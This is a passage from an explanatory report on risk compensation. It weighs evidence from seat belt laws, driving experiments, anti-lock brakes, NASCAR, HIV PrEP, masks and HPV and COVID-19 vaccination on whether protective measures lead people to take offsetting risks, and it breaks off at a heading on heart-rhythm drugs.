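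Laws with primary enforcement reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%, depending on the method. Secondary laws reduced them by about 4% under the usual method and by a statistically insignificant 1% or so under the newer one. In the main estimates, neither type of law had a significant effect on deaths outside the car. The version of the study that Anderson and colleagues published in a journal in 2024 has the same main result.

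Their year-by-year figures also bear on the warning that compensation might develop slowly, shrinking the benefit as drivers got used to belts and became more reckless. The benefit grew over time. Occupant deaths were 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and almost 9% lower four or more years later. Deaths outside the car were slightly lower throughout, though not significantly.

### When deaths outside the car rose

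Anderson and colleagues also report that deaths outside the car rose in some variations on their main analysis. Some variations model percentage changes in the death rate instead of absolute ones, and others give populous states more weight.

| Type of law | Variation | Change in deaths outside the car, 1983–1997 | The same, 1983–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Percentage changes | +10% | +8%, not significant |
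| Secondary | Percentage changes, newer method | Not estimated | +5% |
| Secondary | Weighted by population, newer method | Not estimated | +8% |
| Upgrade from secondary to primary | Weighted by population | +14% | +3%, not significant |
| Upgrade from secondary to primary | Weighted by population, newer method | Not estimated | +9% |

Cohen and Einav found that deaths outside vehicles rose by about 9% under primary laws when they modelled percentage changes. They called this a puzzle and suspected that something other than belts was responsible, because they found no such effect when they looked at belt use directly. Even if belts did cause the increase, the laws still saved lives on balance. About 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. The same model, applied to those totals, gives roughly 2,100 fewer deaths inside and 440 more outside, so the additional deaths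 would cancel about a fifth of the gain.

The upgrades to stricter enforcement are the most awkward case. In the population-weighted estimate for 1983–1997, the death rate outside the car rose two and a half times as much as the rate inside it fell, which would mean that the upgrades did net harm. But only five states and the District of Columbia had upgraded by then, and California had more than half of their combined population, so the result may mostly reflect what happened in California after 1993. When Anderson and colleagues added the later upgrades, the usual method showed the death rate inside the car falling six times as much as the rate outside it rose.

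Chance may not explain all these increases. The paper's tables contain 40 estimates of the effect on people outside the car, including Cohen and Einav's originals. Eight are significant at the lenient 10% level, and all eight are increases. Chance alone would produce about four, and about half of those would be decreases. However, the estimates reuse the same deaths in slightly different ways, so they are not 40 independent tests. They are consistent with some compensation but do not establish it.

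Even the least favourable estimates for primary laws show no net harm, though by a narrow margin. In the main estimate up to 2019, the 95% confidence intervals allow a fall in occupant deaths as small as 3% and a rise in deaths outside the car as large as 13%. Because almost five times as many people died inside cars as outside them, the extra deaths outside would offset about 93% of the lives saved inside, even in this worst combination. The most likely values are a 9% fall inside the car and no increase outside it. The evidence on secondary laws is weaker, and they may have had little effect either way.

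### Why the benefit fell short of official claims

American officials, like British ones, had overestimated the benefits of seat belt use. The government's road safety agency estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated that the same increase would save 1,500 to 3,000.

Maheshri and Winston see a more general problem with studies of crashes, which are biased because they leave out everyone who avoided a crash. They think this bias explains why belts reduce deaths by 40–60% in crash studies, while deaths fall by only 4–9% in studies of state laws. Researchers cannot tell from crash data alone whether belted drivers crash more often because they feel safe, or less often because they are cautious people.

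The criticism is sound, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The larger figures measure a belt's effect on the person wearing it, while the smaller ones measure the effect across a whole state of a law that persuades some people to wear one. Cohen and Einav found that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, from an average of 31% before the first law. According to *Seat belts*, a page by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45%. If everyone were equally likely to crash and the laws didn't change how people drove, occupant deaths should have fallen by about 11.5%. They fell by 5–9%, so between a fifth and just over half of the expected benefit is missing.

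Maheshri and Winston also note that US belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They acknowledge that this comparison ignores other influences on road deaths, but find it hard to name any that could have hidden a large benefit. The comparison has the same weakness as Peltzman's projection, because nobody knows how many people would have died in 2023 if belt use had stayed at 70%. More driving, heavier vehicles and mobile phones could all have increased deaths.

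Compensation is one possible reason for the missing benefit. Another is that the people who obey a new law tend to be careful drivers who were unlikely to crash anyway, while the most dangerous drivers stay unbelted. Cohen and Einav cite several studies in which cautious people were more likely to comply. But this does not seem to hold for teenagers. Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory seat belt laws* (2008) reports a study by Carpenter and Stehr in which the laws had a larger effect on high-school students who drank than on those who did not, and reduced deaths among young people by 8%.

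If compensation explained the whole gap, crashes would have risen by 3–7%, and deaths outside the car should have risen by about as much. An increase of that size is well within the range that Anderson and colleagues could not rule out. The offset share, counting victims inside and outside the car, would then be about 27–70%. If careful drivers account for most of the gap, the true share is lower and could be close to zero.

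## Experiments and direct observation of people given protection

If seat belts make drivers less careful, researchers should be able to observe the change through experiments and roadside measurements. Because these methods measure behaviour directly, researchers can use them to distinguish a driver who speeds up after buckling from a reckless one who never buckles, which they cannot do from death records. Researchers still have to estimate how much harm any increase in speed causes.

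Comparing protected people with unprotected ones is not enough to show how protection affects behavior, because the two groups may already differ in how careful they are. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed the car in front more closely than belted drivers did. It is more likely that careful people wear belts than that belts make people careful. A useful study has to change who is protected, or find an event that did.

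### Putting on a seat belt

Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, had 56 psychology students drive a go-kart around an oval clay track. Each drove 15 laps, took a short break and drove 15 more. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a belt throughout, go without one throughout, put one on at the break, or take one off at the break. He told them to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed. A fence and a safety rail kept the real danger low.

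In the first 15 laps, belted and unbelted students drove about equally fast. Everyone sped up after the break, but students who had just put on a belt cut their lap times by more than students who had worn one all along. The variances Streff reports suggest a gap of roughly four percentage points. *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, which Streff and E. Scott Geller published in 1988, presents this difference as evidence of compensation.

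The experiment is thin evidence. The students who put belts on had been the slowest group before the break, so they may partly have been catching up. Their improvement also did not differ significantly from that of students who started under the same conditions and never wore a belt. Students who took their belts off said they felt less safe but did not slow down. The experiment also provides little evidence about accidents, since students strayed from their lane only 28 times in 1,680 laps. Streff doubted that the effect was strong enough to matter on real roads. The bumpy track kept the belt locked tight, so students could feel it holding them, whereas people in ordinary cars hardly notice theirs.

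The Netherlands' seat belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected, so Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, tested on a Dutch motorway whether wearing a belt changes how people drive. Janssen had planned to have habitual belt wearers drive without belts, but most refused. Only habitual non-wearers therefore drove once with a belt and once without, in a car that recorded their driving four times a second. An earlier report of the experiment, *Seat belt wearing and driving behaviour*, gives the length of the route as 105 km.

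*Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers* (Levelt, 1992), a Dutch review of Janssen's work, reports that the non-wearers' typical speed was 111.1 km/h without a belt and 112.3 km/h with one. Ten of 39 measures of their driving shifted significantly in the risky direction, though five of the ten were different measures of speed. The drivers did compensate for the belt, but only slightly. If crash danger rises with the fourth power of speed, driving 1% faster raises it by about 4%, far less than the 82% increase at which belts would do net harm.

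Some of the non-wearers then promised to wear belts, and they came back three times over the following year. The share of their following times shorter than half a second rose from 5.5% at first to 13.4% at the last visit, compared with 6.7% for non-wearers who had made no promise. The difference in speed had disappeared by then. The increase in tailgating could well matter more than an extra kilometre per hour, but the groups were small, and Janssen chose not to convert any of these changes into accident risk.

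Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, observed drivers in Newfoundland before and after the province made seat belts compulsory, and drivers in Nova Scotia, where the law didn't change. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77%. Relative to Nova Scotians, Newfoundlanders hardly changed how they drove, except that they became slower on four-lane expressways.

Lund and Zador concluded that the compensation hypothesis "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of how deaths change after such laws. That conclusion is slightly too strong. If every newly belted driver had sped up by as much as Janssen's non-wearers, the average speed in Newfoundland would have risen by about 0.7 km/h, which roadside measurements could easily miss. They would have been much less likely to miss a response large enough to cancel the benefit.

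### Compensation in a game played for money

Janssen found far stronger compensation in the laboratory. In two experiments that Levelt describes, people at a computer chose a driving speed for "the coming month" a hundred times in a row. They lost money for every hour on the road and more if they had an accident, and higher speeds made accidents more likely and more expensive. Janssen then halved the chance of an accident at every speed. Participants who knew about the change returned to their old level of risk almost at once, while those who did not know took longer but had also returned to it after 200 more choices.

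This result supports risk homeostasis less than it appears to, because Janssen measured risk per hour. Faster trips take fewer hours, so each trip can become safer while the hourly risk stays the same, as it does for the imaginary commuter who drives 13% faster with a belt. Levelt makes a similar point, that players maximising their earnings would have chosen nearly the same speeds as players holding their risk constant. The game also compressed a month of driving into one choice, so players had accidents often enough to learn from them, which most real drivers do not.

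Hoyes and colleagues found overcompensation on some behaviours in a simulator study. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so it is a poor way to measure how much danger people will accept.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during a hard stop, so the driver can still steer. Because they help prevent crashes, they should provoke more compensation than belts do.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the best-known test of whether drivers compensate for antilock brakes. The study randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without the brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and examined driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. It identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

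Leonard Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* reports that taxis with and without antilock brakes crashed about equally often. But the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and those the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall. A critic who counted crashes would estimate that close to 100% of the brakes' safety benefit was offset, while one who counted injuries would get a lower figure.

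An unchanged crash rate does not prove that drivers became careless, either. Evans compared seven General Motors models from 1992, the first year they had anti-lock brakes, with the 1991 versions. On wet roads, the newer cars were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A driver who brakes no later than before can still stop too quickly for the car behind. (The newer cars also rolled over more often, relative to other crashes, and Evans's data could not explain why.)

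Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months and switched off the anti-lock system for one of the two months. Recruiters told the commuters that the study was a test of recording equipment. Anti-lock brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance, lane changes or any other measure of driving. The sample was very small, but it was large enough to reveal differences between younger and older drivers.

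An earlier closed-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which Mazzae and colleagues discuss, had the opposite result. Drivers who had heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised emergency stops with them drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. Few drivers on public roads have had that preparation. In a national survey, 65% of people who drove cars with anti-lock brakes had received no instruction about them, and 18% of all drivers did not know whether their car had them.

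One study of ordinary drivers did find that behaviour cancelled the benefit. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering followed drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, as airbags and anti-lock brakes were spreading. Mannering told Purdue News that the drivers' response was enough to counter "the modest technological benefits" of both devices. That is an offset share of around 100%, but of a small direct benefit. The drivers had also chosen their own cars, and people who expect to drive more dangerously have a reason to buy safer ones. Following the same drivers over time removes this problem only if how they expect to drive stays the same.

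### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids many of the complications of studying ordinary traffic. Russell Sobel, who studied the American stock car series NASCAR with Todd Nesbit, told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that they could test how the same drivers responded to safer cars on the same tracks and in the same weather. Racing drivers also know exactly what protects them and win money by taking risks, so they should compensate for safer cars with riskier driving more than almost anyone.

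Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers drive more recklessly when their cars are safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), their data ran from 1972 to 1993, and a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five drivers with long careers had more accidents as their cars became safer. But injuries still fell, according to a passage from the paper in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). If a 10% improvement means 10% fewer injuries per accident, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, the extra accidents cancel only 18% of the expected reduction in injuries.

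Later work on NASCAR found a larger response. Andrew Maness analyzed 662 races between 1994 and 2013 and estimated that a 10% improvement in safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). By the same arithmetic, the added recklessness would offset up to 34% of the safety gain.

Neither figure covers everyone at risk. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the rule did not protect. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. So even among professional racing drivers, estimates of how much of the safety benefit their behavior offset range from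 about a fifth to all of it. At the highest estimate, the drivers got no benefit but suffered no net harm.

### HIV pills and the trouble with placebos

Medical trials usually give some participants a placebo and keep everyone from knowing who has the real drug. This is the best way to find out whether a drug works, but it hides risk compensation. Someone who would stop using condoms because they were taking the drug would be just as likely to stop while taking a placebo that might be the drug. Any change in behaviour therefore happens in both groups, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. Participants are also told that the drug may not work, which gives them a good reason to stay careful.

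The first large trial of PrEP, the pills that prevent HIV, was the iPrEx trial of 2010. It gave PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 men and transgender women who had sex with men, and those on PrEP had 44% fewer infections. Because participants did not know which pill they were taking, the trial could not show what would happen once people knew that they were protected.

The PROUD trial in England recruited 544 people at sexual health clinics, nearly all of them gay or bisexual men at high risk of HIV infection (McCormack and colleagues, Lancet, 2016). Half received PrEP at once and half had to wait a year, and everybody knew which group they were in. Three people in the first group caught HIV (1.2 infections per 100 people per year), compared with 20 in the second (9.0 per 100), a reduction of 86% in the infection rate.

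That figure already includes the effect of any extra risks people took because they had the pills. Some people did seem to take more risks. After a year, 21% of those on PrEP reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous three months, compared with 12% of those still waiting. But sexually transmitted infections (STIs) other than HIV were about equally common in both groups once the researchers adjusted for how often each group was tested.

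Studies of PrEP in everyday use found clearer compensation. Traeger and colleagues combined 17 of them in a 2018 review. Most showed more sex without condoms. The odds of rectal chlamydia were about 59% higher with PrEP and the odds of any STI were 24% higher, though the second estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the studies had no randomly chosen comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from rising infection rates among gay men generally.

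More testing also finds more infections. In an Australian study by Traeger and colleagues, published in 2019, STI diagnoses rose about 40% after participants started PrEP, from 69.5 to 98.4 per 100 people per year. But PrEP users get tested every three months, and adjusting for how often participants were tested reduced the increase to 12%.

PrEP prevented about 8 HIV infections per 100 people per year in PROUD. The Australian increase amounts to about 8 extra STI diagnoses per 100 people per year with the adjustment and 29 without it, or roughly one to four for each HIV infection prevented. At that rate, the benefit of PrEP seems to outweigh the harm, because antibiotics cure most of these STIs while HIV requires treatment for life. The balance would be less favourable where HIV is rare, since PrEP would prevent fewer HIV infections while other STIs might increase just as much. Some of the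 extra STIs would also spread to people who do not take PrEP, and gonorrhoea is becoming resistant to antibiotics.

### Masks in waiting lines

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials worried that masks would give people a false sense of security and lead them to stand closer together. Seres and colleagues tested this in Berlin in 2020. An experimenter joined lines outside shops, sometimes with a mask and sometimes without, and measured how far away the next person stood. People kept a greater distance when the experimenter wore a mask.

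In a survey by the same group, people did not think that someone in a mask was more infectious, but they did think the person would want more space, which may explain why they kept farther away. The extra distance might have disappeared when Germany made masks compulsory in shops, because a compulsory mask is little evidence of what the wearer wants. Seres and colleagues therefore ran the experiment both before and after the rule came in. Masks increased the distance in both periods, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

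This is good evidence that people do not crowd a stranger who wears a mask. It is weaker evidence about the original worry, that people take more risks when they wear masks themselves, because the researchers randomized whether the experimenter wore a mask, not whether the next person in line did. Someone who feels safe in their own mask might also compensate by going to more shops, which researchers could not detect by observing the line.

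### When people compensate

Compensation was strongest where theory predicts it, among people who knew about the protection and gained something by taking more risk. Racing drivers could win races, players in Janssen's game could keep more money, and men on PrEP could have sex without condoms. One of these conditions is missing for a person waiting outside a shop, who gains nothing by standing closer to a stranger, and the other for a commuter who has never heard of anti-lock brakes.

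Feelings of safety explain less about how people drive than the theory suggests. In Janssen's study, people who did not usually wear a belt drove faster on the motorway with one on, but said they felt no safer there. Streff's students who took off their belts felt less safe but drove just as fast. People may be bad at reporting such feelings, or a belt may change how they drive in some other way, for example by reminding them that they are in a study.

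Volunteers are also a poor sample for this purpose. The habitual wearers who refused to unbuckle for Janssen were probably among the most cautious people in the study, and nobody could measure how they would have driven without belts. The most reckless drivers rarely volunteer to have their speed recorded. Volunteers also know that researchers cannot ethically expose them to serious danger. Streff suspected that some students drove as they did because they trusted the university not to let them get hurt.

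Short experiments can miss a response that takes time to develop. Janssen's newly belted drivers tailgated most often at the end of the year. In the 2018 review by Traeger and colleagues, the link between PrEP and other STIs was stronger in more recent studies, perhaps because people had by then learned how well the pills worked.

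## Surveys and health records on vaccination and riskier behaviour

Drug regulators first licensed vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) in 2006. The vaccine does little for people who have already caught the virus, so most programmes offer it to girls of about 12 or 13, before most of them have had sex. Some critics expected vaccination to encourage riskier sex because girls would feel protected against every sexually transmitted infection (STI). Others thought girls would take the offer of the vaccine as permission to have sex. Kasting, Shapiro and colleagues (2016), in *Tempest in a teapot*, quote Canadian Catholic bishops who said that vaccinating girls at school "sends a message that early sexual intercourse is allowed". In the surveys Kasting and colleagues cite, 16–26% of parents worried about riskier behaviour, but only 3–6% gave this as a reason for refusing the vaccine.

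Girls who have the HPV vaccine by the age of 16 are about 80% less likely to get cervical cancer. By the same arithmetic as for seat belts, exposure to HPV would have to rise fivefold to cancel that benefit, and a change in behaviour that large would be obvious. A much smaller change could still lead to more pregnancies or more cases of chlamydia and gonorrhoea, which the vaccine does not prevent, so researchers have mostly looked for increases in these.

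### Asking girls about sex

In the simplest studies, young women report whether they have had the vaccine and whether they have had sex. Some of these surveys found that vaccinated women were more likely to have had sex. But Kasting and colleagues note that about half the women in such surveys had started having sex before their vaccination, so the vaccine can't have been why they started. Doctors also recommend the vaccine more strongly to patients they believe are sexually active.

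Other surveys found that vaccinated women were more careful. In a large survey of Nordic women, those vaccinated through an organised programme before they first had sex were far less likely to go without contraception that first time (odds ratio 0.27). The vaccine itself probably did not cause this difference. Parents who accept a vaccine for their daughters are probably also more likely to talk to them about contraception, and girls who keep medical appointments may be more cautious in general.

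The bias can run in either direction. Japan stopped recommending the vaccine in 2013. *Internet Survey of Awareness and Behavior Related to HPV Vaccination in Japan* reports that, among 828 women aged 16 to 20, those who were unvaccinated tended to be more sexually active. In the Netherlands, vaccinated girls were more likely to drink alcohol and to have had sex. Such differences can't be counted as either harms or extra benefits of the vaccine.

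Girls may also give false answers. *No difference in sexual behavior of adolescent girls* reports a survey of 400 Ugandan schoolgirls in which three vaccinated girls (1.5%) and five unvaccinated girls (2.5%) said they had had sex. The paper acknowledges that the girls may have feared their parents or teachers would find out.

A later Ugandan study, *Significantly Reduced Genoprevalence of Vaccine-Type HPV-16/18 Infections*, found that vaccinated women had started having sex about seven months earlier than unvaccinated women. This is weak evidence for the critics' view, because the vaccinated women were also eight months younger and the study excluded anyone who had never had sex. A younger group selected this way will have a lower average starting age whatever the vaccine does, because it leaves out more of the women who will start later.

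One English survey compared schools, which avoided much of the problem that families choose whether girls are vaccinated. At four schools that offered the vaccine, 41.2% of girls aged 16 or 17 had had sex, compared with 41.6% at three schools that did not. This comparison would also capture any effect on girls who took the offer itself as permission to have sex. But it covered only seven schools, and the result is compatible with the odds of having had sex being 40% higher at schools that offered the vaccine.

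### Following Dutch girls for two years

Donken, Tami and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, surveyed 2,989 girls every six months for two years, starting when they were 16 or 17. They took each girl's vaccination status from a national register rather than from her memory. Repeated surveys, unlike a single one, can show whether the behaviour of vaccinated and unvaccinated girls diverges over time.

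The share of vaccinated girls who had ever had sex rose from 56% to 80%, while among unvaccinated girls it rose from 52% to 71%. Vaccinated girls were also less likely to always use a condom with a steady partner, but they used condoms as often as unvaccinated girls did with casual partners.

Donken and colleagues concluded that vaccination had probably not changed behaviour, and most of their figures support this. The difference in condom use with steady partners did not grow significantly over time, and vaccinated girls were more likely to use other contraception. At the end of the study, sexually active vaccinated girls averaged slightly fewer partners than sexually active unvaccinated girls (3.0 compared with 3.4). When girls who had never had sex were included, both groups averaged about 2.4 partners, so vaccinated girls were no more exposed to infection by this measure.

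The widening gap in sexual experience is still consistent with riskier behaviour, which the study can't rule out as a cause. The Netherlands had offered these girls the vaccine in 2009, more than a year before the first questionnaire, so nobody knows how the vaccinated and unvaccinated girls differed beforehand. Only 15% of the girls invited took part, and almost half of those dropped out before the last round.

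### Clinic records and insurance claims

Unlike surveys, medical records don't depend on what girls are willing to admit. Bednarczyk and colleagues (2012) used the records of an American health plan to follow 1,398 girls for up to three years from the age of 11 or 12, when very few would have had sex. They adjusted for how often each girl had seen a doctor, since girls who go more often are more likely to get both a vaccine and a diagnosis. Vaccinated girls had no significant increase in pregnancies, sexually transmitted infections, related tests or advice on contraception. But so few girls that young had an infection that the estimates for infections were imprecise. The estimated chlamydia rate was 32% lower among vaccinated girls, with a 95% confidence interval from 94% lower to almost eight times as high.

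Jena and colleagues (2015) used insurance claims for about 208,000 American girls aged 12 to 18. Vaccinated girls were more likely to have an STI than unvaccinated girls of the same age in the same areas, even before they were vaccinated. In the year before vaccination, the rates were 4.3 per 1,000 among vaccinated girls and 2.8 among unvaccinated girls. In the year after, they were 6.8 and 4.2. The later difference of about 60% therefore doesn't show on its own that vaccination raised infections.

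Jena and colleagues therefore compared how much infections rose in each group. They rose by about 58% among vaccinated girls and 50% among the others, as expected when teenagers get a year older. The odds of infection rose only 5% more for vaccinated girls, with a confidence interval from 20% less to 38% more. Comparing increases removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups. The comparison would be biased if girls tended to get vaccinated just before they became sexually active, but that bias would make the vaccine look more harmful than it is.

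### Before and after a programme began

Researchers can also compare whole populations before and after vaccination starts, so the results don't depend on which girls choose the vaccine. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, vaccination at school began in 2008. Using large school surveys, Ogilvie and colleagues (2018) reported that the share of girls who had ever had sex fell from 21.3% in 2003 to 20.6% in 2008 and 18.3% in 2013. Condom use rose and pregnancies became rarer.

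Surveys in Spain and Britain found the opposite trend. *Direct, indirect and total effectiveness of bivalent HPV vaccine in women* reports that in Galicia, Spain, 37% of young women surveyed before vaccination had first had sex by the age of 16, compared with 58% of those surveyed afterwards. In *Human papillomavirus (HPV) in young women in Britain*, the share of sexually experienced women aged 18 to 20 who had started before 16 rose from 29% to 39% between two national surveys. Many of the women in the second British survey had turned 16 before the country's programme began in 2008, so the vaccine can't explain much of that rise. Teenage sexual behaviour changes for many reasons, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the vaccine's effect from the others. The fall in British Columbia is therefore not evidence that vaccination makes girls more cautious, but it is evidence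 against vaccination making them much less cautious.

In Britain, infections with the two HPV types the vaccine targets roughly halved among women aged 18 to 20, even though more of them had started having sex early.

### Girls born just before and just after the cut-off

The Canadian province of Ontario began offering free HPV vaccination to girls in Grade 8 in September 2007. *Individual- and Regional-level determinants of Human Papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine refusal* reports that girls born in 1994 were the first to qualify. Girls born in December 1993 therefore missed the programme by a few weeks, though there is no reason to expect their families to differ from those of girls born in January 1994.

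Smith and colleagues (2015) compared 131,781 girls born in the two years before the cut-off with 128,712 born in the two years after it, who qualified for the vaccine. About half of the girls who qualified had the vaccine, and almost none of the others did. The comparison included every girl in both groups, vaccinated or not, so the researchers scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who had the vaccine. If STIs had been 1 per 1,000 higher among girls who qualified, for instance, the effect on vaccinated girls would have been about 2 per 1,000.

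The study found no increase in pregnancies or in STIs other than HPV. It estimated that vaccination reduced these STIs by 19% (confidence interval from 37% fewer to 4% more) and pregnancies by 1% (from 21% fewer to 23% more). This is the best single study of the question because birth dates determined which girls were eligible for the vaccine. Two small weaknesses are that health records show only diagnosed infections, and that about 4% of girls were not in the school year their birth date implied, which blurs the comparison slightly.

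### What the reviews add

Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies, including several of those above, and concluded that none showed riskier behaviour after vaccination. Madhivanan and colleagues (2016), in *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination and Sexual Disinhibition in Females*, reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries, with 527,475 participants, and also found no evidence of it. They judged most of the studies to be of moderate or weak quality. Agreement among weak studies that share a bias adds little evidence, so it matters less than the results from Ontario and from insurance claims.

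In November 2025, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a much larger review of studies outside randomised trials. Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, included six studies that used STIs as a measure of sexual activity. They concluded that the vaccine probably does not increase it, although they rated all six studies at serious or critical risk of bias. (One of their tables seems to show that vaccinated women in a small study had 2.3 times the odds of chlamydia. Kasting and colleagues report the same figure for unvaccinated women, and Henschke and colleagues' own text lists the study among those with fewer infections after vaccination.)

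### Whether vaccinated women skip screening

Vaccinated women might also compensate by skipping cervical screening, which finds abnormal cells before they become cancerous. They still need screening because the vaccine does not protect against every type of HPV that causes cancer, but a woman who believes she is fully protected may not bother to go.

Suppose screening prevents 70% of cervical cancers and vaccination prevents 80%. Of 100 women who would otherwise get cancer, 30 still get it with screening alone and 6 with both. If all of them stopped going for screening once they were vaccinated, 20 would get it. The vaccine would then prevent 10 cancers instead of 24, so the offset share would be 58%. Even if every vaccinated woman stopped screening, vaccination would do net harm only if screening alone prevented more cancers than vaccination alone.

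Henschke and colleagues found ten studies of screening attendance, and most reported that vaccinated women attended more often than unvaccinated women. In one American study, women who had one dose attended 14% more often than unvaccinated women, those who had two doses attended 39% more often, and those who had three attended 60% more often. The extra doses are unlikely to have caused this increase. Women who come back for every dose are presumably also more likely to attend screening, so these figures can't show what the same women would have done without the vaccine. In the one study that compared periods before and after vaccination began, screening attendance fell by 5% between 2000 and 2012, but other changes, such as a change in the recommended age for screening, could have caused the fall.

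### Cancer and disease rates

Cancer rates among vaccinated women already include the effects of any riskier sex or missed screening. Henschke and colleagues combined studies covering millions of women and found that those who had the HPV vaccine by age 16 were 80% less likely to develop cervical cancer (confidence interval 56% to 91%). Cases of high-grade abnormal cells, which can turn into cancer, fell by 74% in the same age group.

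An English study compared women born in different years, which avoids much of the problem that vaccinated women may have had a lower risk to begin with. Cervical cancer was 87% less common among women eligible for the vaccine at 12 or 13, and 34% less common among those eligible at 16 to 18.

These results also limit how much of the benefit riskier behaviour could have cancelled. The two HPV types that every vaccine covers cause about 70% of cervical cancers worldwide, so an 80% reduction is at least as large as one would expect if nobody changed their behaviour. Riskier behaviour could still have cancelled a modest part of the benefit, because the estimate is uncertain and the vaccines may give some protection against related types.

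Another check is to compare everyday results with those of randomised trials. Blinded vaccine trials, like the placebo trials of HIV pills, leave out any change in behaviour that the protection causes. If girls outside trials took many more risks, the vaccine should work less well for them, but it seems to work better. According to CIDRAP's *HPV vaccines provide strong protection against cervical cancer, 2 new reviews suggest*, a second Cochrane review found that vaccination in trials cut high-grade abnormalities from the targeted HPV types by 60% after six years. That review, *Human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination for the prevention of cervical cancer*, says trials probably understate the benefit for young girls, because many participants were older and some already had the virus. This difference could hide a small loss of benefit from riskier behaviour, but hardly a large one.

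Some figures look as if the vaccine increased the harm it was meant to prevent. One study in Henschke and colleagues' review reports rates of genital warts, which HPV also causes, by age at vaccination and number of doses.

| Age at vaccination | Change in warts after one dose | After two doses | After three doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 | −71% | −78% | −84% |
| 15 to 16 | −62% | −68% | −80% |
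| 17 to 18 | −44% | −51% | −71% |
| 19 or older | +36% | +3%, not significant | −24% |

Many of the adult women who had one dose probably already had HPV, and women who seek out the vaccine as adults often do so because they know they are at risk. This is a better explanation than the idea that one dose makes them reckless. American states with more seat belt use once appeared to have more road deaths for a similar reason.

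### COVID-19 vaccination

The evidence on whether vaccinated people take more risks is more mixed for COVID-19 than for HPV. People had more to gain from taking risks after a COVID-19 vaccine, because they had spent months avoiding friends, relatives and workplaces.

Hunter and Brainard (2021) reanalysed data from Israel and estimated that the daily infection rate roughly doubled in the first eight days after a first dose, before the vaccine could have had much effect. They suggested that people had become less cautious. But people who feel ill usually postpone vaccination, so infections would be unusually rare in the first few days and then rise even if nobody changed their behaviour.

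Wright and colleagues (2022) matched vaccinated British adults with similar people who were still waiting for a vaccine. They found little sign that vaccinated people became less likely to follow the rules on distancing and masks. Buckell and colleagues (2023) used a large national infection survey and also found that people's own vaccination made little difference to how much they socialised or went out to work. However, after adjusting for changes in the official rules, they found that people took more risks as vaccination became more common around them. A study that only compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people would miss this, because both groups take more risks.

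Some people may have relaxed before they had any protection. In a survey experiment in Sweden, Andersson and colleagues (2021) gave a random group of people encouraging information about the coming vaccines, which made them less willing to keep their distance and stay at home. The experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. If people acted on those intentions, they would take more risk with no vaccine protection to offset it, at a time when expecting a vaccine soon gave them more reason than usual to avoid infection.

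Small changes in behaviour can also matter more in a fast-moving epidemic than on the road. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak shrinks. If everyone then has 20% more contacts, the average rises to 1.08 and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new cases per round is about six times what it would have been. The simple break-even calculation, which assumes that 20% more exposure means 20% more harm, can therefore badly understate the damage. Some of the damage also falls on people without protection. By 2022 the vaccines still prevented most deaths but a much smaller share of infections, so a vaccinated person who went out more was fairly safe but could infect someone who was not.

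Riskier behaviour after vaccination is very unlikely to have made COVID-19 vaccines harmful on balance. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year of use. Their model assumed that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines, which is doubtful, so the true number is probably lower. But for riskier behaviour to have cancelled the whole benefit, people without vaccines would have had to prevent all 14.4 million deaths by being more careful, which would have meant another year of isolation.

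## Protective programmes that trials and long records showed to be harmful

The evidence went against critics who said that seat belts and HPV vaccination do net harm. But some other protective measures did make things worse, and in the clearest cases researchers discovered this while trying to measure a benefit.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

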